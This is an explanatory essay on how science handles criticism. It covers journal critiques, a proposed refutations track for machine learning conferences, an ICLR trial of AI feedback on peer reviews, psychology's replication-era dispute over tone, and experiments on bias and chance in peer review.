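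The 39 articles had drawn 58 critiques. Authors replied to 44 of these and maintained in 41 replies that their core claims were unchanged. Only two critiques led to a correction. Hardwicke and colleagues did not judge whether the critics were right, so these figures don't show that the authors were wrong to stand by their claims. Forty-five of the 58 critiques raised points of interpretation, on which competent people can disagree without either side making a demonstrable mistake. The study also could not count critiques that editors had rejected, or those that critics never wrote because the deadline had passed.

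Of the 58 critiques, 51 contained no new data or analysis, and nearly all of them would have been ineligible under the new-work requirement for commentaries at *Psychological Science*. Many of the critics could not have reanalyzed the data, because the articles behind 43 of the critiques did not say whether the data were available, and the articles behind only 3 said that they were. An insider might get the data by writing to a colleague. The original authors also did little new work when they defended their papers. Of their 44 replies, four included new analyses and two included new data.

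Clinical medicine had the shortest letters and no general requirement for new work, and it published the most criticism. This might mean that critics care more about not having to do new work than about having more words. It might also mean that more people read medical papers closely because patients' lives depend on them. We can't separate these explanations using the study's data.

### A place for refutations in machine learning

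Schaeffer and colleagues propose that machine learning conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track, which would treat a sound refutation as a contribution in itself. These conferences sometimes accept critical papers in their main programs, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such papers have a harder time there because many reviewers don't care about the work being criticized and a few have ties to it. Critiques published elsewhere get little attention. For example, one in *Distill*, a respected online journal, has 2% as many citations as the well-known paper it criticizes.

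Under the proposal, the conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, as journals do with errata. Reviewers would check that the criticized authors knew of the objections and had a chance to respond. Evidence of this could include public exchanges between the critic and the author, so reviewers might have to give up double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know one another's names. The organizers would probably start with a pilot. Reviewers would judge whether a submission was correct, rigorous and constructive, whether it addressed the substance of the paper, and how much it changed the field's understanding of influential work.

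Schaeffer and colleagues call a submission "constructive" if it aims to improve the record and guide later research, in a professional tone, without being merely dismissive or punitive. It may offer a correction or another interpretation but doesn't have to, so a bare refutation could qualify, although a hostile reviewer could still call it dismissive. The other criteria also exclude more than they seem to. Reviewers would reject submissions that only challenge errors of attribution. Francesco Orabona, a coauthor of the proposal, had objected that other researchers published the main idea of an award-winning 2023 paper eight years before it, and a strict reviewer might reject that objection under this rule. Reviewers would also weigh the influence of the criticized paper, which would count against someone who finds a serious error in an obscure safety evaluation.

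Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the track could attract nitpicking, personal attacks presented as science, and organized campaigns against authors of highly cited papers. They also accept that refutations can be wrong. One team reported that a defense against manipulated images did not work, then had to revise its claims after finding errors in its own experiments. As a safeguard, Schaeffer and colleagues would give the criticized authors a special role in the review. Those authors know the work best and will catch a critic's mistakes, but they also have the strongest interest in seeing the critique fail. Hardwicke and colleagues advise journals that such authors can give useful feedback but that editors can't treat them as neutral.

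NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has taken a narrower step for 2026 by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track, according to its *MLRC 2026* announcement. Joelle Pineau started the challenge in 2018 to get researchers to repeat published work. The organizers say that novelty, the field's usual standard, gives little reward to people who check results, and that careful failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. Under NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers*, a paper must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and it appears in that journal's proceedings, not in those of NeurIPS. It must also concern work published in 2025 or later, so a critique of the 2022 award winner would not be eligible.

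The main difference from the proposal is that reproducibility has to be the central focus. Someone who reran nothing and only pointed out that a proof assumes more than it proves would have no obvious place in the track. The track still requires a contribution, but critics who run experiments can now win recognition without proposing a replacement. The challenge's website, MLRC (2026), lists 16 accepted papers. One of the two Outstanding Paper Awards went to the critique that Schaeffer and two coauthors had written as a sample submission for their proposed track. It reexamines a method for choosing each next word when a language model writes, and concludes from the original paper's evidence and from new experiments with that paper's code that the central claim lacks support. The Best Paper Award went to *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*,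 by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, which used AI to compare 100 papers with their code and listed 609 discrepancies. Both papers find fault without rebuilding what they criticize, but both took a great deal of new work.

### Prompting reviewers to be more constructive

The constructiveness norm also applies to reviews written before publication, when authors can still act on the advice. The organizers of ICLR, another large machine learning conference, tested using software to enforce the norm. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomized trial, which covered 44,831 reviews of 11,553 papers submitted for the 2025 conference. The researchers chose at random whether none, half or all of a paper's reviews would be eligible for feedback from an AI system built from several copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5.

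The system read the paper and the review, then looked for comments that were vague or unprofessional, or that the paper had already answered. About an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, the system posted suggestions that only the reviewer and the conference's program chairs could see. Reviewers knew the suggestions came from an AI and could ignore them.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. The revised reviews grew by 80 words on average. Across all reviews selected for feedback, including unchanged ones, the average gain over the control group was 14 words. Authors wrote 6% longer rebuttals to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% longer replies. Two AI researchers, who did not know which version was which, preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 pairs. But Thakkar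 and colleagues drew those pairs from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result is weak evidence about the typical review.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The average change in reviewers' scores did not differ significantly either. With this many papers, a large effect would have shown up, although a rise of two or three percentage points remains possible. On the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, call the result consistent with their aim, which was to improve the discussion and not to argue for or against papers. The result would also fit if the longer reviews mostly contained the same objections. Acceptance is a poor measure of error correction in any case, because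 clearer reviews could expose more fatal flaws and also help authors repair more of the minor ones, and the two effects would cancel out in the acceptance rate.

The system made two kinds of request, which took reviewers very different amounts of effort. Some were for more detail. One reviewer had complained that three theorems depended on a strong assumption. After the system asked why that was a problem, the reviewer named two earlier works that went beyond the assumption, which gave the authors something definite to answer. Other requests were for a way forward when the objection was already complete. One reviewer wrote that a method "can only support binary labels", meaning that it can sort things into only two classes, and the system advised asking the authors about the implications and possible extensions. Another reviewer, who thought a paper too narrow, pasted in the system's two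 suggested questions word for word, which made the review longer without adding any criticism.

Suggestions like these can also soften an objection. *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes an email about a reviewer's complaint that the authors had tested their method mainly on one unpopular family of language models. The reviewer had also named a better choice. The AI system called this helpful and suggested also asking the authors to explain their rationale. Authors can answer that question with a paragraph, but the original complaint called for an experiment. In the paper's surveys and interviews, reviewers from the conference welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgment.

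The trial provides little evidence about civility, since most of the suggestions concerned vague comments and few dealt with tone. It also can't show how many people withhold criticism because they are expected to offer a remedy. ICLR's reviewers had already agreed to write a review, so a request for more detail took them a few extra minutes. A reader who notices an error in a published paper has no such duty and can drop the matter if asked for more detail.

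## The dispute over tone in psychology's replication crisis

Psychology has a fuller record than most fields of an argument about the tone of its critics. In the early 2010s, psychologists repeated a number of well-known experiments and failed to get the same results. Repeating an experiment takes more work than almost any other way of criticizing it, and editors like to ask critics for new work. Even so, some of the original researchers and their allies called these critics bullies, and later terrorists.

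### The charge of "replication bullying"

In 2008, the psychologist Simone Schnall and two colleagues reported that thoughts of cleanliness make people's moral judgments less severe. In one experiment, 40 students unscrambled either words such as "pure" and "immaculate" or neutral words, then judged acts such as eating one's dog after a car has run it over. Those who had seen the clean words judged less harshly. *Replication Crisis in Psychology Research Turns Ugly and Odd* (Bartlett, 2014) reports that three researchers at Michigan State University repeated the experiment with 208 people and found no effect.

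The replication appeared in a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* made up of registered reports, which a journal accepts based on the study plan and publishes whatever the result. *Registered Reports*, the issue's editorial, explains that the editors invited the original authors to review the plans but not the finished papers.

When Schnall saw the data, she thought they had a fatal flaw, a ceiling effect. For 10 of the 12 questions, the most common answer was the top of the scale. People who already think an act is as wrong as the scale allows can't show a harsher judgment, so a difference between the groups might not appear. The replicators dropped the extreme answers and still found no difference, but Schnall objected that this threw away 38.5% of the data from one experiment and 44% from the other. Most of the methodologists who looked into the question sided with the replicators,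 including the psychologist Tal Yarkoni, who wrote a post titled *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*.

Schnall used the word "bullying" for announcing failed replications with glee, for hinting at fraud or at p-hacking (trying analyses until one gives a statistically significant result), and for editors' abuse of their power, but not for replication itself. Brent Donnellan, one of the replicators, had called the result an "epic fail" in a blog post titled "Go Big or Go Home". The charge applied to this post and not to the journal paper presenting the evidence, in which the same team had written only that they "found little support" for the original idea.

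Daniel Gilbert, a prominent Harvard psychologist, went further and called certain replicators "shameless little bullies" and "second stringers". *Why Psychologists' Food Fight Matters* points out that the Michigan State team consisted of two graduate students and their adviser, while Schnall had tenure at Cambridge. "Second stringers" refers to the replicators' standing and does not explain why the effect did not appear among 208 people.

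Schnall also had trouble getting an objection published. According to her account, which the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reposted, two editors of the special issue refused to print a commentary and suggested writing a blog post instead. The journal's editor in chief overruled them. In their reply, the replicators accused Schnall of "CARKing", or critiquing after the results are known. Some authors do approve a method and then find fault with it only when they dislike the result. But nobody can see a ceiling effect until the data are in, so a ban on late criticism would rule out Schnall's objection whether or not it was right.

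Schnall reported losing a grant after an interviewer asked whether her work was related to that of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who had fabricated data. The funders may have had other reasons. She also wrote that her graduate students were afraid to publish.

### Fiske's column and the replies

In September 2016, a draft column by Susan Fiske of Princeton University began to circulate online. Fiske had written it for the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), an organization she had once led. Discover's *Terrorist Fiske Jab*, by the blogger Neuroskeptic, quotes the phrases that caused the uproar, including "destructo-critics" and "methodological terrorism". In the published version, *A Call to Change Science's Culture of Shaming*, Fiske changed "terrorism" to "intimidation". She also changed the claim that colleagues "are leaving the field" to say that they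 "have reported leaving" it, but she kept "self-appointed data police".

Fiske's best argument concerns conduct that has little to do with debate. Critics had reportedly sent unsolicited attacks to researchers' tenure committees and to the sponsors of their talks. A tenure committee can't correct a paper, so a letter to one can hurt a researcher, who may never get to respond, without helping to correct the error. Fiske also described insults, including a remark that her late father, a methodologist, would be ashamed of her. Dozens of people had told her that they feared retaliation if they spoke publicly, and she had heard of graduate students giving up on academic careers and senior professors retiring early.

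Some of this harm can happen without anyone being rude. Ledgerwood's *What Do We Want Our Scientific Discourse to Look Like?*, a collection of psychologists' views, quotes Christian Crandall's observation that individually civil posts can overwhelm a person when they arrive together. A civility norm can't prevent that, because no single critic has broken it.

Fiske's list of abuses also includes automatic emails about wrongly rounded p-values. These may be a nuisance, but they do point out small errors. Her remedy was to keep criticism in private messages, moderated groups and journals, where editors and reviewers check it for "tone, substance, and legitimacy". But journals publish very little criticism, as Hardwicke and colleagues found, so critics who kept to journals would often have been unable to publish.

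In *There is no "tone" problem in psychology*, Yarkoni accepted that Fiske's informants existed but objected that she did not show how common their experience was. He rewrote her paragraph twice, once with people leaving because of the field's sloppy statistics and once with students fleeing cruel advisers. Each version sounds as alarming as the original and rests on the same kind of evidence. This is a fair criticism of Fiske's evidence, but Yarkoni had no count either, and people who fear retaliation are unlikely to supply public examples.

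Yarkoni also argued that rudeness doesn't make an objection less true. He imagined a stranger who insults a driver while yelling that the car's engine is on fire, and then doesn't help put it out. The stranger breaks both the civility norm and the constructiveness norm, but the driver still has to deal with the fire. Yarkoni thought scientists likewise have a duty to answer the substance of a rude criticism, though they may object to the insults. The analogy works well for errors that are easy to confirm. A driver can quickly see whether the engine is on fire, but an accusation of p-hacking may take weeks to check, and an author who receives many has to decide which to check first.

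Andrew Gelman, the statistician whose blog was a center of this kind of criticism, replied by pointing to unreliable results, including some of Fiske's own. *A new front in the statistics wars?*, by the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2016), quotes the reply at length. A 2005 paper by Fiske, Amy Cuddy and Michael Norton had reported two test statistics as 5.03 and 11.14, but recalculation gave 1.8 and 3.3. The usual threshold for statistical significance is about 2, so one of the paper's claims no longer met it. The three said that correcting the errors didn't change their conclusion. Gelman also noted that Fiske, who wanted criticism to go through peer review, had attacked unnamed people in a column that was not peer reviewed.

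Mistakes in Fiske's paper don't show that nobody wrote to tenure committees. Gelman's reply is more convincing as an explanation of the critics' impatience, and the field's record supports it. *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology* (Lakens, 2025) reports that the Reproducibility Project repeated 100 psychology studies and got statistically significant results in 36% of them. It also covers ego depletion, the idea that people use up their self-control as they exercise it. A published review had combined 198 tests of the idea, but two later replications, with 2,141 and 3,531 participants, found an effect of about zero. The idea's original proponents ran the second replication.

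Mayo also quotes the statistician Jeff Leek, who admitted to having trashed a paper online, on why the tone is so harsh. Leek argued that statisticians have little influence at journals, so they complain on the internet and exaggerate to get attention, much as scientists exaggerate to get published. If so, journals' screening may cause some of the rudeness that editors dislike. Leek wanted to make it easier for researchers to admit errors without ruining their careers. Mayo, who called the terrorism analogy "reprehensible", asked how this would work with authors who deny that their errors matter.

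In January 2018, Pardis Sabeti, a computational geneticist at Harvard, renewed the appeal for restraint in the *Boston Globe*. She argued that attacks had become so personal that bystanders were afraid to defend the targets. She also compared psychology with human genomics, which had published many false positives too. According to APS's *Members in the Media*, she said that geneticists had moved to better methods about ten years earlier without much incivility. This shows that a field can reform politely. However, geneticists had a new technology that let them cheaply test variants across the whole genome, and giving up an old method is easier when a better one is available.

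*Tone deaf?* (2018), from the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports the reactions. In *Slate*, Daniel Engber pointed out that nearly all of Sabeti's examples of cruel rhetoric came from Gelman's blog and its comments and concerned one person, Amy Cuddy. Engber also thought that social psychology had done more to fix its problems than most fields. Neither Fiske nor Sabeti showed how common abuse was, because Fiske gave many cases without details and Sabeti's details came mostly from a single case.

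### Drawing the boundary of proper criticism

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn's idea of boundary-work helps explain how a complaint about tone can become a reason not to answer a criticism. In a 1983 paper, Gieryn described how scientists treat certain traits as marks of real science and use them to exclude rivals. The traits can change with the rival. When the Victorian physicist John Tyndall contrasted science with religion, he stressed that it was empirical and useful, but when he contrasted it with engineering, he stressed theory and knowledge for its own sake.

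People can draw the same kind of line between proper and improper criticism. They list the traits of a proper critic, observe that someone lacks them, and conclude that the person's objection needs no answer. Fiske took the first two steps. She described proper critics as temperate and working through monitored channels, and called the others "self-appointed". She did not say that authors could ignore what the others had found. But she named no one, and Neuroskeptic complained that readers couldn't tell where she drew the line. An author could therefore apply the label to any blogger whose criticism was unwelcome.

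Reformers also limited whom they would try to persuade. Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University and a leading advocate of registered reports, told the BPS magazine, "I don't have time to coddle the unconvincable." He preferred to concentrate on funders, editors and younger researchers. *What is critical metascience and why is it important?* rejects a different reason for ignoring critics of the reform movement, the fear that enemies of science will exploit what they say. It argues that the same fear would justify ignoring the reformers' own attacks on psychology.

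Identifying boundary-work doesn't settle who is right. Gieryn's examples include the Edinburgh anatomists who kept phrenologists out of science, and phrenology, which claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, was false. The concept draws attention to the grounds for exclusion. An anatomist can answer phrenologists by showing that the skull doesn't follow the shape of the brain, but not merely by saying that they aren't gentlemen.

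In *The Tone Debate*, Derksen and Field (2022) find that psychologists tried to settle the dispute over tone by drawing up codes of conduct, appealing to virtues such as humility, and adopting practices meant to change themselves. Psychologists also began to question polemical debate, a style popular in many scientific communities. Ledgerwood's collection contains examples of these efforts, such as Amy Summerville's hope that each psychologist would be both "a compassionate teacher" and "a teachable learner", which asks for a change of character as well as vocabulary.

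Derksen and Field compare these efforts with the ethics of Robert Boyle's 17th-century experimental philosophy, drawing on an analysis by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer. Boyle wanted experimenters to report modestly and to dispute findings without attacking people. These manners helped people who disagreed about causes keep working together, but they also separated insiders from outsiders. Thomas Hobbes, who rejected Boyle's whole experimental program, never became a member of the Royal Society. Rules like Boyle's are better suited to disputes between people who share a method than to attacks on the method itself.

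Yarkoni observed that someone who believes a whole line of research can't answer its own questions has to say something painful, however politely. Repeated valid criticism of a researcher's papers eventually reflects on the researcher's ability, even if no critic mentions it. Critics who write polemically can at least state that conclusion openly. A code of conduct that forbids casting doubt on colleagues' competence would let critics list the errors but not say what the errors suggest about the researcher's ability.

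Rules against discussing motives raise a similar problem. Another of Ledgerwood's contributors, Roger Giner-Sorolla, proposed that critics treat errors only as errors and avoid implying other motives "even if you suspect them to be true". This is usually good advice, since critics are poor judges of motive. But fraud helped start the crisis, and a critic who suspects fraud and follows this advice has to keep quiet or raise the suspicion elsewhere, such as with a university's misconduct office.

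The dispute has since died down. Michael Inzlicht, who moderated a Facebook group for these debates in 2016, recalls insults from both sides. In *My Year Moderating the Psychology Wars* (2025), he calls that year the worst of his academic life, and by July 2026 he judged the wars "mostly over". Lakens reports that authors now seldom submit a commentary when someone replicates their work. Codes of conduct may have helped, but so may familiarity, because a failed replication is less humiliating when it has happened to many others.

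### What became of the disputed findings

Later research can sometimes test a label such as "incompetent". In 2012, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues failed to replicate a famous experiment by John Bargh, in which people who had read words associated with old age walked more slowly afterward. Lakens recalls that the paper was hard to publish because one reviewer kept opposing it. It eventually appeared in *PLOS One*, which judges papers on rigor, not novelty. Bargh responded with a blog post titled "Nothing in their heads", in which he disparaged the journal's standards and listed "incompetent or ill-informed researchers" among the possible reasons for such failures. Other teams then failed to replicate more of his findings, and psychologists came to agree that incompetence was not the cause. Lakens was an editor of the 2014 special issue and so had a side in these disputes, but the later failed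 replications are on record.

The charge that a replicator is incompetent can be tested, because it implies that competent researchers will find the effect. Calling a critic a bully or a terrorist implies nothing about the effect, so a critic who turns out to be right may still be a bully. The outcome shows only that the charge was a bad reason to ignore the critic.

Most of the criticism that Sabeti deplored was about power posing. In 2010, Dana Carney, Amy Cuddy and Andy Yap reported on 42 people who held either expansive or cramped poses for two minutes. Afterward, those in the expansive poses had higher testosterone and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, were more willing to gamble and felt more powerful. Cuddy presented the work in one of the most popular TED talks. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 people. Participants again felt more powerful,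 but their hormones and willingness to take risks did not change.

In September 2016, the month Fiske's draft became public, Carney posted a statement saying, "I do not believe that 'power pose' effects are real." She explained that the original sample was tiny, that the team had checked the results while still adding participants, and that they had asked many questions about feelings of power and reported the ones that worked. Authors rarely admit all this publicly, and Carney did so while the field was still fighting over tone.

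Later reviews found some support for power posing. In 2017, Joseph Simmons and Uri Simonsohn examined the significant p-values from 33 studies. If an effect is real, such values should cluster near zero, but these were distributed much as they would be if there were no effect. In 2018, Cuddy and two colleagues applied the same method to a larger set of studies and found evidence of an effect, especially on feelings of power. A 2022 meta-analysis of data from almost 10,000 people, by Robert Körner and colleagues, found that posture reliably affected what people said about themselves. The evidence for effects on behavior was weaker, and there was no clear effect on hormones. Most of the studies had no neutral pose for comparison, so the difference might come from slumping rather than from standing tall. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.

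The critics were therefore right about the hormones, which had made the claim striking, and probably right about the gambling. Anyone who said posture does nothing went too far. But the correction can't be credited to the harsh comments, because Ranehill and colleagues had published the main evidence in an ordinary journal article. The comments may have brought that evidence more attention, and they may also have made it harder for Cuddy to concede. She left her tenure-track post at Harvard in 2017. No one can know how the dispute would have gone without the insults.

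One or two cases can't tell us how often critics who attract such labels are right. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) notes that there is little empirical evidence on the effects of criticism, and that researchers understand its consequences for careers only in the extreme case of retraction. People also remember the famous cases partly because the critics won, and easily forget abusive critics who were wrong. Skeptics also had an advantage in psychology. Someone who doubted all 100 studies in the Reproducibility Project without reading them would have seen 64 replications fail to reach significance, although a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false. The same skeptic would do much worse in a field with more reliable results.

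Lakens describes a sample of disputes in which original authors objected to replications. Researchers reran ten studies that had failed to replicate in the Reproducibility Project, with changes that the original authors had suggested. The changes produced a significant but extremely small effect in two studies and made no difference in six. In the other two, there may have been small effects that the tests missed. The original authors were right often enough that their objections deserved consideration, but addressing those objections rarely made a finding replicate.

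Nobody has done the same for critics accused of abuse. Such a study would need a list of people accused before anyone knew whether they were right, along with polite critics of similar papers for comparison. Fiske did not name the people she had in mind because, she said, smears were already damaging the field. This spared them a public shaming, but it also means nobody can check whether their objections were correct.

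## How peer review treats novel and dissenting work

Journals and funding bodies provide better evidence of how experts treat dissent than the dispute over tone does, because they judge thousands of submissions and researchers can send the same paper to many reviewers with one detail changed. When the paper contradicts its field, these experiments show how peer review treats a polite objection that is full of new data. Reviewers who reject such a paper seldom mention its tone. They cite a small sample or weak methods, and it is hard to tell when that is the real reason.

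### Unwelcome results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers for a behaviorist psychology journal to judge a short manuscript about an invented experiment in which some preschool children won toys for solving puzzles. Behaviorists recommended rewarding children for schoolwork, while their critics argued that children lose interest in an activity once the rewards stop. All the reviewers read the same introduction and methods, but one group saw a graph that favored the behaviorist view, and another saw the graph with the labels on two of the curves swapped, which turned the result against behaviorism.

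Sixty-seven reviewers replied. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the methods 4.2 on average when the results favored behaviorism and 2.4 when the results went against it, although the methods were identical. Their publication recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between accepting the paper with moderate revisions and either demanding major revisions or rejecting it. Reviewers who saw no results gave an average recommendation of 3.4, about the same as those who saw results favoring behaviorism.

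The manuscript also contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. In it, the experimenters divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who received welcome results pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who received unwelcome results. The reviewers who disliked the results did better on this point, and part of the unfairness was that the other group checked too little.

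With only 12 to 14 reviewers in each group, these averages are rough. Mahoney also inferred the reviewers' views from the journal they worked for and recruited no opponents of behaviorism for comparison. A reviewer with good reason to believe that rewards work may reasonably suspect a hidden flaw in a study that finds the opposite. That suspicion would justify checking the unwelcome paper more closely than usual, but not checking the welcome one less closely.

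A larger trial found the same pattern with null results. According to EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers for two orthopedics journals one of two versions of a clinical trial report, which described either a positive finding or no difference between treatments. Reviewers of the positive version were more likely to recommend publication, scored the methods higher and found fewer errors. The bias may be weaker than these studies suggest. Discover reports that a later preregistered experiment found a smaller effect than most earlier ones.

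### Novel proposals

Grant reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet, which leaves more room for opinion. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied a grant competition for research on hormone-related disease at a US medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 faculty members 15 of the 150 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants did not know each other's names.

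The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of the medical literature. The keywords were the standard subject terms that librarians attach to medical papers. The researchers had the background data for this analysis only for proposals from within the university, which had received 689 of the 2,130 scores. Those scores rose slightly with novelty among the more conventional proposals and then dropped for the most novel fifth. A straight-line fit, adjusted for topic, length and the applicants' publications, puts the most novel proposals about 2.7 points below the least novel.

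Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may actually be worse on average. Novelty as they measure it is also different from dissent. A proposal can combine two keywords for the first time without contradicting anyone, and a refutation of a famous result might count as entirely conventional if it has the same keywords as the original.

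Boudreau and colleagues assigned evaluators at random, so their evidence on expertise is stronger. The evaluators whose own work was furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about a point higher than those whose work was closest. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more problems. If so, a dissenter can expect the harshest scores from the most qualified evaluators, and harshness alone doesn't show that they are protecting their own position in the field.

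Reviewers often see one another's opinions before they settle on a score. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested the effect of this in two grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 proposals. After an evaluator had scored a proposal, the researchers showed them invented scores attributed to other reviewers and let them revise their own. Evaluators who saw lower scores than their own cut theirs by 0.76 points on average, relative to those who saw scores similar to their own. Those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

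The comparison is not quite fair, because evaluators who start near the top of the scale have little room to go up. Among those who started in the middle, the changes were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap widened again, to 0.91 and 0.51, when the researchers compared each evaluator's own changes across several proposals. The evaluators' explanations are more informative. One who had seen invented scores of 1 to 3 went from 5 to 3, citing a factor that the proposed study had not controlled for. The weakness may well have been real, but as in Mahoney's experiment, people reported more faults once they had a reason to look for them.

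Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, describe another disadvantage for novel work, which arises even when no reviewer is biased. Funders typically rank proposals by their average score, and novel ideas seldom get high marks from everyone. A proposal scored 9, 9 and 2 averages 6.7, so it ranks below one that all three reviewers score 7.

### How much of the decision is chance

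In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale and got very similar results. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

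| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Same figure if both had chosen at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figure is 2a(1 − a), the share of papers on which two committees would disagree if each accepted a share a by lot. The real committees disagreed less than that, but a second committee would still have replaced half of the accepted papers. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25. Three papers were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced about one.

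Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the disagreement to individual taste. They modeled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers see, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the officials who had handled the 2021 papers about the disagreements, they found that some arose because one committee had noticed a faulty proof or method that the other missed.

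Reviewers elsewhere seem no more consistent. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) collected the reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several disciplines between 2017 and 2025. When one reviewer's scores put a paper above another, a second reviewer's scores put them in the same order 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A lottery of this kind can exclude a minority view even if no reviewer is biased against it. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its middling papers more or less at random, and 40 of these papers take the usual side of a question while two take the other. About ten of the 40 will get in, and the chance that none do is roughly one in 100,000. The chance that both dissenting papers are rejected is (3/4)², or 56%. Over many years the minority would still get its proportional share of places, but in more than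 half of those years the audience would hear only the usual side.

Authors can reduce this risk by trying again. If the two dissenting papers go to three such conferences, the chance that neither ever gets in falls to (3/4)⁶, or 18%. *The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* found that 243 of the 331 rejected articles it tracked from one journal (73%) later appeared elsewhere, after an average delay of almost nine months. Rejection more often ends a project for grant applicants, who drop between a third and a half of their rejected projects, according to earlier research. An outsider with one paper and no salary for research has less reason than most to keep trying.

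Chance in reviewing also helps dissenters. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references, and that if reviewers are bound to make errors, it may be better for the errors to vary. A paper that violates a standard shared by every committee will be rejected everywhere, but if the decisions depend on luck, it will eventually be accepted somewhere. Training reviewers to agree could therefore make things worse for minority views if the shared standard is mistaken.

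### Rejection to prevent harm

The reviewers in Mahoney's experiment presumably thought they were judging the methods. Other reviewers may oppose a paper they know is sound. Clark, Jussim and colleagues (2023), in *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, define scientific censorship as action to keep an idea from an audience for reasons other than low scientific quality. They argue that scientists themselves often do this, usually with good intentions. A scientist may want to protect a colleague from a backlash, or vulnerable groups from people who would misuse a finding. Many also fear for their own reputations.

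Such motives are hard to detect because the usual grounds for rejection are flexible. Nearly every study has flaws, so a reviewer who worries about a finding can almost always cite one, perhaps without realizing that they would have forgiven it in a more agreeable paper. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which ethics boards received research proposals identical except for the kind of discrimination to be studied. The boards were more likely to reject proposals to test for discrimination against white men than proposals to test for discrimination against women and minorities. The boards gave respectable reasons, such as a small sample, but applied them inconsistently.

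Much of the other evidence comes from surveys. In a survey of faculty at four-year US colleges, 34% said that peers had pressured them to avoid controversial research, and 25% said they were very or extremely likely to censor themselves in academic publications. These answers are evidence about whether people speak up, not about what reviewers do. We also can't tell from them whether the unspoken claims were true, since someone who keeps quiet about a weak idea also counts as self-censoring.

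The ecologist Mark Vellend has rare direct evidence of a reviewer's motive, because the reviewer stated it in writing. In 2013, Vellend submitted a paper to *Nature* that combined many earlier studies of plant diversity. Ecologists generally believed that the worldwide loss of species also showed up locally, but Vellend's team found no net loss at the local scale, because newly arrived species had replaced those that disappeared. *The Science Police*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes the first reviewer, who could "appreciate counter-intuitive findings" but thought that the policy implications called for a higher standard. The reviewer acknowledged that the paper carefully limited its claim to local diversity, but said that journalists would ignore the limit and that it was "important not to pave the way" for the public to conclude that biodiversity was not declining.

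*Nature* rejected the paper, but it rejects most submissions and might have rejected this one even without the objection of the reviewer who feared public confusion. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published it soon afterward, and that confusion did not follow, although the paper might have drawn more attention in *Nature*. Vellend worried that other reviewers might shade their reports out of the same fear without saying so. Peter Kareiva and Michelle Marvier, ecologists who have edited journals in the field, recall reviewers who worried as much about political fallout as about rigor. But they too are parties to a dispute over the aims of conservation, and the magazine's account is from Vellend's side.

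When another scientist kept sending Vellend hostile emails about the work, Vellend asked the person to stop unless the tone became more constructive. The scientist refused and promised to be Vellend's "personal scientific watchdog". The magazine does not report whether any of the emails contained a valid objection.

### The case that most rejections are sound

Clark and colleagues accept that rejecting a paper for failing ordinary standards is not censorship, and that scientists who submit weak papers can wrongly believe they were censored. Several scientists say that journals suppressed their unorthodox views on COVID-19, but nobody can know how those journals would have treated papers with the same methods and conventional results.

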